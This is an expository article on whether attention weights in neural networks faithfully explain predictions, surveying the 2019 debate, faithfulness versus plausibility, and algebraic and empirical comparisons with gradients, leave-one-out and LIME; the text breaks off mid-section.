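# Do attention weights faithfully explain neural network predictions?

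## What are attention weights, and what would it take for them to explain a prediction?

In a neural network, attention is a component that combines many items, such as the words of a sentence or the regions of an image, into a single vector by taking a weighted sum. The network computes new weights for each input. These attention weights are never negative and sum to 1, so each is a share of the total. They are easy to display as a heat map, with each word shaded according to its weight. Many papers have presented such heat maps as explanations of a network's predictions. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether the maps show what the network relied on, and much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means.

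### From a sentence to a weighted sum

Suppose a network sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the review is "the film was dull". An encoder turns each of the four words into a vector, its hidden state $h_t$. In the older models that the dispute began with, the encoder is usually a recurrent network, which processes the sentence word by word in both directions. A scoring function then compares each hidden state with another vector, the query $q$, and gives each word a score $e_t$. In question answering, the query encodes the question. A review comes with no question, so the query can be a vector that is learned in training and then used for every input.

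Two scoring functions cover most of the literature. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced additive scoring, in which a small neural network does the comparing:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, used a scaled dot product:

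$$e_t = \frac{h_t \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters and $m$ is the length of the vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ keeps long vectors from producing large scores. If the components of two vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $m$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step into a range where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning.

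That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$. The weighted sum and the classifier follow:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_s \exp(e_s)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the result into a probability. If the four words had scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, the softmax would give them weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, and the heat map would show "dull" in a dark shade and the other words in pale ones.

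The classifier receives only the sum. Training adjusts the weights, along with every other parameter, to make the predictions more accurate, not to make the weights informative to a reader. The 0.81 is also the weight on the hidden state at "dull", not on the word alone. Bahdanau and colleagues note that each hidden state in their encoder carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position.

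The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses self-attention, in which the items of one sequence weight one another. Learned projections give every word a query, a key and a value vector. The query of "dull" meets the keys of all four words, the softmax turns the four scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the four value vectors feeds the new representation of "dull". Every other word gets the same treatment. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and $d_k$ the length of a key, the whole computation is

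$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model of Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such computations, called heads, in parallel in each of its encoder's six layers. A residual connection around each attention step added the step's input back to its output. If each word counts as one item, the encoder produces 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 weights for "the film was dull", compared with four in the review classifier. Anyone who draws a heat map of a transformer's attention must therefore choose a head, a layer or some average.

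Attention can be applied to any set of feature vectors, not just those representing words, and they can have any arrangement in space or time, as Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) point out in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. Spatial attention assigns weights to places. When a network captions a photograph, an image encoder supplies one vector per region and the current state of the caption-writing part serves as the query, so each new word gets its own map of weights over the picture. Temporal attention assigns weights to moments. For example, a network that names the action in a video clip can compute one vector per frame and then take a weighted average of these vectors.

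### How an alignment became an explanation

People first treated attention weights as explanations in machine translation, where there was some reason to do so. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector, and they translated long sentences less well. Bahdanau and colleagues had the network compute a new weighted sum over the source words before producing each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the English-to-French score rose from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

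They then plotted the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French along the other, and took brighter cells to mark the source positions that mattered more for each French word. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, but the pattern reversed where French reverses the English word order. In "European Economic Area", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", and the weight for the next words fell on "Economic" and then "European". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weight was spread over both "the" and "man", which is sensible because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

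Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid, which is probably why it convinced people. But the check only compares the weights with the reader's own idea of the alignment. Bahdanau and colleagues report that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". They did not test whether the network would have chosen a different French word if the weight had been on other words.

Two years later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, stated this reading in words that others repeated. They wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and in the same sentence limited the claim to tasks with an alignment between input and output, such as translation or summarisation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quoted the sentence as the common view in the field but left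 out the limit. The omission matters because a sentiment classifier has one label for the whole text and nothing to align it with, and such classifiers make up much of what Jain and Wallace tested. They also note that work on translation seldom emphasises interpretability.

By then the claim had spread well beyond translation. Jain and Wallace cite six papers from 2015 to 2018 that make it, and concede that one of the pair had made it too. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might also make models more interpretable. After the dispute had begun, Brauwers and Frasincar still called each weight a "direct indication" of how important a feature vector is relative to the others.

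Some more recent work is warier. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models produce a word that the instruction forbids, describes attention weights as a "routing" signal and warns against treating them as a direct indicator of information use. Its measurements give the warning some support. When the pressure to produce the word was high, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention share of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. A reader could not have predicted from these averages alone whether the model would comply.

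### Faithful and plausible

A heat map can persuade people without accurately describing the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) gives an example of an explanation that could be faithful without being plausible, in which an AI system's explanation is that the god of thunder is angry. Few people would accept this, but the explanation is faithful if the system does base its predictions on that belief, and the system's designer would very much need to know.

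Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and who assumes the accompanying explanation describes the program's actual reasoning. With such an explanation, the judge gives weight to reasoning the program didn't use.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but they would learn nothing about which words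 it used.

Heat maps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. The words in a phrase like "not bad" don't contribute independently. Because every explanation simplifies, a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

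Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a model classified a particular review as negative, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. The dispute over attention weights has mostly concerned local explanations. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, classifies work by Clark and colleagues (2019) as global. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT, an early transformer, whose weights link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners. This helps explain how BERT handles grammar, but not why it would classify a particular review as negative.

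### Two yardsticks

To test whether weights are faithful, a researcher needs some other estimate of what the prediction depended on. Leave-one-out importance comes from removing one word, running the model again and recording how far the output moves. In the notation of Jain and Wallace,

$$\Delta\hat{y}_t = \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x_{-t}),\, \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

where $x_{-t}$ is the input without word $t$ and TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes this is just the change in the probability of "negative". If removing "dull" takes that probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the importance of "dull" is 0.40.

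Li and colleagues, who called the procedure erasure, measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label and kept its sign, so they could also find words whose removal improves the model's prediction. For example, the model did better on the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" when "bonehead" was removed.

Gradient importance is how sensitive the output is to a very small change in one input item, roughly $g_t = |\partial \hat{y} / \partial x_t|$. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed it, so their version leaves out the effect a word has on the prediction by changing those weights.

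Jain and Wallace used both measures because they have a known meaning, but concede that neither is ground truth. Leave-one-out is unreliable when information is redundant. In a review that calls a film "dull and boring", removing either adjective may change the prediction very little because the other is enough, so both look unimportant. Li and colleagues found a similar problem within word vectors. One dimension of a widely used set of vectors dominated almost every task, but when they removed it and retrained the model, another took its place, and with both removed, performance did not drop. Removing words also leaves fragments like "the film was", which may resemble nothing in the training data, so some of the measured change may come from the oddness of the fragment.

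The gradient avoids broken sentences, but it describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the input, and a word can only be present or absent. Li and colleagues object that using a first derivative to measure importance assumes the score is a linear combination of the input features, which they consider far too strong an assumption. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with several attribution methods, including variants of gradient importance, and found only slight agreement among them. They concluded that consistency between methods should not be a criterion for judging an explanation. So attention weights could be right despite disagreeing with another method, or could agree with it because both make the same mistakes.

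### What the disputants mean by "explanation"

The question can still be made fairly exact by asking whether, for a single prediction, the ranking or the size of the attention weights matches how much the prediction depended on each item. Ranking is the easier standard, since it requires only that "dull" mattered more than "film". For size to match, weights of 0.81 and 0.11 would require "dull" to have mattered about seven times as much. A shaded heat map suggests that the sizes are meaningful, but Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Jain and Wallace computed, can support only claims about ranking.

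Not everyone in the dispute accepts this as the question. Bibal and colleagues surveyed the replies to the 2019 papers and found that contributors came from different areas, often did not cite one another, and lacked common definitions. Jain and Wallace hold that an explanation must be exclusive, so if quite different weights would have produced the same prediction, the learned weights explain it no better than those would. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answer that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that several can hold for the same prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace compare explanations of the same decision, one input at a time, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter compare whole models and ask whether another trained model could reach the same predictions with different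 weights.

Other papers in the survey use "explanation" in different senses. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) asked people whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction, and the judges agreed very strongly (a Cohen's κ above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this is evidence only of plausibility. Grimsley and colleagues (2020) hold that attention weights cannot give a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network. They propose non-causal kinds of explanation instead. Liu and colleagues (2020) think the debate started too early, before anyone had a good definition.

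Some of these positions are compatible. Attention weights may be one legitimate description of a computation and still be a poor guide to which words mattered. But a judge or doctor reading a heat map wants to know what the prediction depended on. If a different but equally good map really exists, that is a problem for this purpose under any definition of explanation.

The field still has not settled its definitions. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the claims of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the gap is large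 enough to remain even with considerable error. They consider faithfulness usually necessary but never sufficient, since an explanation can be correct but too coarse to be useful. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

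## Why can a large weight have little effect on the output?

A large attention weight on a vector adds almost nothing to the prediction if the classifier barely responds to that vector. In a network with one attention layer and a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the exact gap between the weight and its effect. The same algebra explains much of what researchers have measured in larger models.

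### The score as a sum of contributions

Take the review classifier described above and look at its score $s$, the number that $\sigma$ converts into a probability. Because the classifier is linear, one can apply it to each item first and add up afterwards:

$$s = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t, \qquad u_t = \theta \cdot v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the value vector of item $t$, which in the review classifier is its hidden state. The value effect $u_t$ is the score the classifier would give if all the weight were on that item. The product $\alpha_t u_t$ is the item's contribution. A heat map shows $\alpha_t$ but not $u_t$.

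| Item | Weight | Value effect | Contribution | Score without the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| Second | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.16 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.74 |

The contributions add up to a score of 0.47. The first item has a weight of 0.7 but makes the smallest contribution in magnitude, while the second adds 0.6 with a weight of only 0.2.

The last column complicates this. Deleting the first item raises the score from 0.47 to 1.33, a larger change than deleting either of the others. The weights must sum to 1, so when the first item goes, the other two take over its share and their weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The first item added almost nothing itself, but it kept the others small. If the remaining attention scores stay as they were, deleting item $k$ lowers the score by

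$$s - s_{-k} = \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(u_k - s)$$

This is zero when $u_k = s$, however large the weight. The contribution, by contrast, is how much the score drops if we set an item's weight to zero and leave the other weights unchanged. An item can therefore have little effect by one measure and a large effect by the other.

Now suppose all three value effects equal 2. The score is then $2\sum_t \alpha_t = 2$, whatever the weights are. Each item's contribution is exactly proportional to its weight, but moving weight between items or deleting an item doesn't change the score. A heat map with one very dark word would correctly show the contributions to the weighted sum, but the network would have made the same prediction if the large weight had been on any other word.

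### Many weightings, one score

Different weights can give the same score even when the value effects are unequal. With $T$ items, the weights have $T-1$ degrees of freedom because they must sum to 1. Fixing the score adds one more linear equation, which in general leaves a $(T-2)$-dimensional set of weightings. For a 179-word review, this set has 177 dimensions.

In the example with three items, the sets of weights that give a score of 0.47 form a line segment. One end is 0, 0.494 and 0.506, and the other is about 0.872, 0.128 and 0. A softmax can approach these end points but not reach them, since it never produces an exact zero. The first item's weight can therefore be anywhere between 0 and about 0.872 without changing the prediction, provided the other two weights adjust to match.

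The number of dimensions doesn't measure how far apart the weightings are, though. If the score in the example were 2.9, close to the highest possible value of 3, the second item would need a weight of at least 0.96. An extreme score can restrict the weights to quite a narrow range, as long as few items have extreme value effects. The count also doesn't account for how the network produces its weights. A trained network computes one weighting for a given review. The others are counterfactual, and someone would have to put them in by hand, as researchers did with the adversarial weights in the 2019 dispute.

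### Short value vectors

A value effect can be small simply because the value vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a transformer head as a weighted sum of transformed vectors,

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

and measured the length of each weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. They ran BERT, which in this version has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

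Clark and colleagues found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator, a token that marks the end of a paragraph and has no content of its own. They guessed that a head does this when it has nothing useful to add. Later measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues fit that guess, because the separator's transformed vectors are so short that its contribution is generally small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. Researchers now call tokens that collect weight in this way attention sinks.

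For commas and full stops the correlation was only −0.25, and for ordinary tokens it was −0.06, so the systematic cancelling occurs mostly at a few special tokens. Vector lengths also vary among other tokens, but usually not by much. Within a head, the standard deviation averaged 22% of the mean, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. If one ordinary word has ten times the weight of another, its weighted vector is probably longer too, but a ranking based on the difference between 0.11 and 0.09 is much less reliable.

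BERT also discounts common words more through their vectors than through their weights, so a heat map of the weights would not show most of the discount. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and weight was 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

The same correction improves the alignment grids that first made attention look like an explanation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times and aligned each target word with the source word that had either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, using vector lengths cut the average alignment error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs score 28.4% and 21.0% on the same test. Vector lengths did better because the end-of-sentence token had again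 attracted large weights, but its vectors were short. The lower error rate is mainly evidence of plausibility, since it measures agreement with a human reference.

The value effect depends on direction as well as length. A long vector at right angles to $\theta$ adds nothing to the score, and one that points away from $\theta$ lowers it.

### Weight on evidence against the prediction

In the example, the third item has a negative value effect, so more weight on it lowers the score. A heat map of attention weights cannot show this because the weights are never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant-style review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative and gave both phrases positive weights, although the praise presumably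 counted against that classification.

Their faithfulness violation test measures how often this happens to the most prominent item. It takes the item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight in absolute value, removes it and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A violation occurs when $\Delta C$ and the explanation weight have opposite signs. For raw attention, this means the model becomes more confident without the item it weighted most.

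Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets covering six tasks, from sentiment analysis to answering questions about images. For text, they used recurrent and convolutional encoders, each with additive or dot-product attention. For images, they used two older-style models and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. They averaged over three ways of removing an item: cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token or, for an image region, a vector of zeros. The table gives the average share of violations.

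| Explanation | Older attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention weight | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention weight × vector length | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Attention weight × its gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

In the older models, the item with the largest weight was more likely than a random one to support the prediction, but it still worked against the prediction nearly a third of the time. In the two transformers, attention weights were hardly better than random. Multiplying the weights by vector length helped only a little, as one would expect, since the result is also never negative and so can't show whether an item supports or opposes the prediction.

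The last method succeeds because of the algebra above. If $s = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t$, the gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $u_t$, so the weight times its gradient is exactly the contribution, $\alpha_t u_t$. In deeper models this holds only approximately, and the violation rate is correspondingly higher. When Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their text models, the rate rose for almost every explanation method.

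They attribute raw attention's poor results to its inability to express a negative influence. Their ablation suggests that this is only part of the problem. On Yelp reviews, the violation rate was 0.31 for attention weights and 0.02 for weights times gradients. Keeping only the gradient's sign gave 0.16, and keeping only its size, which leaves every explanation weight positive, gave 0.15. Size alone also had a lower violation rate than sign alone on news articles (0.07 against 0.18) and on questions about images (0.25 against 0.27). Raw attention seems to fail at least as much because it gives the most weight to the wrong item as because it gives the item the wrong sign.

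The test also ignores how large the change in confidence is. If removing an item barely changes confidence, the sign of the change is close to random. Some of the 0.454 in transformers may come from top-weighted items that had almost no effect, rather than from items that had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues concede that removing items creates unusual inputs, which is why they averaged over three removal methods.

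### Weight on a position, not a word

Even an exact contribution belongs to a hidden state, which can mix information from several words. Suppose that the state at "was" consists of 20% "was" and 80% "dull", that the state at "dull" consists only of "dull", and that their weights are 0.6 and 0.1. The heat map would show "was" as the important word, but "dull" would account for $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$ of the sum. Real encoders are not linear, so their hidden states don't divide into exact percentages like these.

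Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state in BERT. They found strong mixing. A token's share in the hidden state at its own position fell steadily with depth, though it usually remained the largest single share, and most of the rest came from nearby tokens. In a separate experiment, they used 408 sentence pairs to train a mapping from hidden states back to input tokens. It could mostly recover which token a state had started from, though less reliably in the later layers. This gives some support to heat maps, which treat the weight on a position as weight on the token there. But a hidden state from which "was" can be recovered may still contain mostly information from other tokens. Summing the weights on one position over several layers, a common practice, therefore adds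 up weights on a different mixture in each layer.

Mixing can also make the value effects equal. Liu and colleagues cite work by Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) on recurrent encoders whose hidden states are similar. If the vectors are nearly the same, moving weight from one to another has little effect on the output.

### Redundant evidence

A heavily weighted word can support a prediction even though the network would make the same prediction without it, as in the "dull and boring" review. Suppose "dull" and "boring" each have a weight of 0.45 and a value effect of −3, and the rest of the review has a weight of 0.1 and a value effect of 0. The score is −2.7. Deleting "dull" raises the weight of "boring" to 0.82 and changes the score to −2.45, a difference of only 9%, although "dull" had almost half the weight. Splitting the 0.9 differently between the two words, say as 0.8 and 0.1, would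 not change the original score.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, describe a film review with several favourable passages, where a high weight on any one of them would be enough for a positive classification. They call this overdetermination and think it may be harmless in text classification. It seems harmless if the reader wants only one sufficient reason for the prediction, but a reader who assumes that the words with low weights are irrelevant will be wrong.

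### When the output does not determine the weights

The count of $T-2$ dimensions was for a single score. Brunner and colleagues asked whether different weights can meet a stricter condition, leaving the whole output vector of a transformer head unchanged. They call the weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

Stack the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ of the $T$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $M$. For one query with a row of weights $a$, the head's output is $aM$. The head first squeezes every token into a value vector of length $d_v$, so $M$ has a rank of at most $d_v$. If there are more tokens than that, some rows are linear combinations of others, and there are non-zero vectors $z$ with $zM = 0$. These vectors form the null space, and adding one of them changes nothing:

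$$(a + z)M = aM$$

For $a + z$ to be a set of attention weights, its entries must sum to 1 and none may be negative. The first condition requires the entries of $z$ to sum to 0, which removes one dimension and leaves at least $T - d_v - 1$. Making $z$ small enough satisfies the second, because a softmax gives every token a weight above zero. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so for an input of 128 tokens there are at least 63 dimensions along which the weights can change without changing the output. Setting $d_v = 1$ gives $T-2$, the same as in the single-score case.

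The weights cannot always move far in these directions. Brunner and colleagues note that a weight close to zero leaves little room to move in any direction that would lower it, and that if one token has nearly all the weight, there may be no usable alternative set of weights. The argument is therefore strongest for long inputs with attention spread across many tokens.

To remove the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output, they subtracted the weights' projection onto the null space and called the result effective attention. On BERT, effective attention was identical to the raw weights for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as inputs grew longer. In the middle layers, effective attention lacked raw attention's peak on separators, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

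*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis starts from finished weights and ignores how the head generates them. A head can only produce weights that its queries and keys allow, and the length of the key vectors strongly affects how many alternative weights are possible. The objection narrows the set of alternatives, but it doesn't show that the network's own weights affected the output.

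Naim and Asher accept that non-identifiable weights cannot support the claim that the prediction would have been different had the weights been different. They try to fix this by replacing the weights with "efficient attention", a projection of the weights that keeps the head's output the same and still sums to 1. In their experiments, the original weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights had the same projection up to rounding, and replacing a projection with a different one changed the predictions.

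They also claim to prove that projected weights are never negative, so that one can read them as shares. This is not true in general. With value effects of 0, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the projection gives about 0.66, 0.41 and −0.07. The first item still has the largest weight, although its value effect of 0 adds nothing to the score, so the projected weights are unique but do not measure contributions.

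Training sometimes produces misleading attention weights even when better ones are possible. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial inputs out of nine segments, only one of which determined the label. A simple attention model trained on 200 of these inputs classified with 100% accuracy but gave the relevant segment the highest weight in only about 67% of cases. For one of the three classes, the model put the weight on background segments, and its classifier learned to assign the resulting mixture to that class. The same architecture allowed weights that always picked the relevant segment, but training did not reward them. In another example, the classifier was powerful enough to find the label even in a plain average of all nine segments.

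Pandey and colleagues count weights as interpretable if they point to the segment that determines the true label, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. A model that recognises one class by the absence of the others relies on the background in a sense. But a user who saw the weight on one patch of background would draw the wrong conclusion, because the model could have used another patch equally well.

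### What gradients and perturbations include

If weights leave out the value effects, do the usual alternatives include them? Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, answered this with algebra for a small transformer. It has one layer with any number of heads, no residual connections and no non-linear layers after the attention, and a linear classifier reads the output at a special classification token. In the notation used above, with a single head, their first theorem gives the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding $x_t$ of word $t$, the vector that enters the layer:

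$$\nabla_{x_t} s = \alpha_t W_v^\top \theta + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{m}}\,(u_t - s)\,W_k^\top q$$

The matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys. The first term is the effect of changing the word's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing the attention weights. Both are proportional to $\alpha_t$, so gradients and weights correlate to some extent in this model. The second term also contains $u_t - s$, the factor from the formula for deleting an item. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding, and the first term then becomes $\alpha_t u_t$, which is the contribution.

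The second theorem concerns LIME, a widely used perturbation method. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear model to the results, whose coefficients serve as the explanation. For long documents and many samples, the coefficient of word $t$ approaches

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha_t^{\circ} u_t^{\circ}\right)$$

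where $\alpha_t^{\circ}$ and $u_t^{\circ}$ are the weight and value effect of the placeholder at the same position, the weight being computed for a text made up entirely of placeholders. The contribution appears again, this time relative to that of the placeholder. A LIME explanation therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of placeholder, as Lopardo and colleagues point out.

They emphasize the case $u_t = 0$, in which the classifier cancels a word completely, so the word's attention weight has no influence on LIME's coefficient, however large the weight is. In one review they show, both the average and the maximum attention over the heads ranked "popular" as the most important word, but LIME and the gradient methods did not. All the methods ranked "questionable" highly, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the embedding marked it as negative.

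The theorem about gradients is exact for this model. The theorem about LIME also assumes that every word in the document is different, that the document fills only a small part of the model's input window, and that the attention scores and value vectors stay within fixed bounds as the window grows. With bounded scores, no weight can be more than a constant multiple of the average, so every weight shrinks towards zero as the window grows. Deleting a word then hardly changes the weights of the others, and the complication in the last column of the first table disappears. A heat map in which one word has 0.7 of the weight is far from this limit.

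Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods yield more useful insights than attention weights, but they prove only that the methods differ and that gradient and perturbation methods take the classifier into account. At least in a model as simple as theirs, one could account for the classifier more directly by multiplying each attention weight by its value effect. They have no formula for deeper models. In a six-layer classifier, they found a correlation of 0.67 between the absolute values of LIME's coefficients and the average attention in the first layer, but they report this for only one film review.

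## What did the first tests find, and were they fair?

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights rank words as gradients and leave-one-out importance do, and whether other weights would have produced the same prediction. With recurrent encoders, the rankings agreed only weakly, and very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the first result but disputed the second with four tests. Their results varied considerably by dataset, and several supported Jain and Wallace.

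### Do the weights rank words as other measures do?

The models were small by today's standards, with one recurrent encoder and one attention layer. Jain and Wallace trained them on seven text classification datasets, four question-answering datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from the other. The texts to classify ranged from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries, which the model sorted by whether the patient had diabetes.

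For each text, the first tests computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and an importance measure. Kendall's τ is the share of all word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance.

For comparison, they tested an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information from another word. The table gives the mean τ for the two classes in four datasets.

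| Dataset (classes) | Recurrent, gradient | Averaging, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews (negative / positive) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball / hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News (world / business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |

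Across all datasets, the gradient correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging one. Jain and Wallace suspect the difference arises because the recurrent model's hidden states mix words together. The two encoders performed about equally well on the classification tasks, so a user who wanted a more readable heat map could have chosen the simpler model with little loss in performance.

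Part of the averaging encoder's advantage comes from the measure itself, however. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed gradients. For the score $s$, this gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\theta^\top\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\ \text{ (averaging)}, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \sum_r \alpha_r\,\theta^\top\frac{\partial h_r}{\partial x_t}\ \text{ (recurrent)}$$

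In the averaging model, a word's own weight multiplies its gradient, so the two rankings are almost certain to be related. In the recurrent model, the gradient for "dull" also includes the weights at every other position that "dull" has influenced. Leave-one-out is a better check because the model recomputes its weights after each deletion. Attention also agreed more closely with leave-one-out in the averaging model than in the recurrent one, by about 0.375 on average.

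### Is rank correlation a fair measure?

In a long review, most words hardly matter, and any two rankings will order them more or less at random. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this noise may lower τ. Suppose attention and gradients agree perfectly on the five most important words of a 115-word newsgroup post, the average length in that dataset, and order the other 110 at random. Only 560 of the 6,555 pairs of words include one of the top five, so the expected τ is about 0.09. The recurrent model scored roughly the same on baseball posts, the lowest gradient figure in the table. That score is therefore compatible with perfect agreement on the most important words, though it is not evidence of it.

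Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, yet that correlation was generally higher than attention's correlation with either measure, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise should also have affected the averaging encoder, which did much better, so noise cannot account for the whole result. Jain and Wallace concede that the top few words might still agree, but point out that it is difficult to decide how many words to count and then to correlate two lists that contain different words. They also concede that it is subjective how strong a correlation should be before one trusts the weights.

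In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) object to judging attention by its agreement with other importance measures, because those measures can also disagree with one another. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, LIME and a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT had a τ of only 0.07 on IMDb reviews. DeepLIFT agreed better with a summary of the attention weights (0.25). If low agreement were enough to reject attention, it would also be enough to reject LIME. The objection has less force against Jain and Wallace's 2019 result, because Neely and colleagues found considerably more agreement between methods in a recurrent model of the kind Jain and Wallace tested. They propose trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match human intuition, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

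Other measures avoid some of the problems with τ. One is faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes as

$$\text{Corr}_S\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Big)$$

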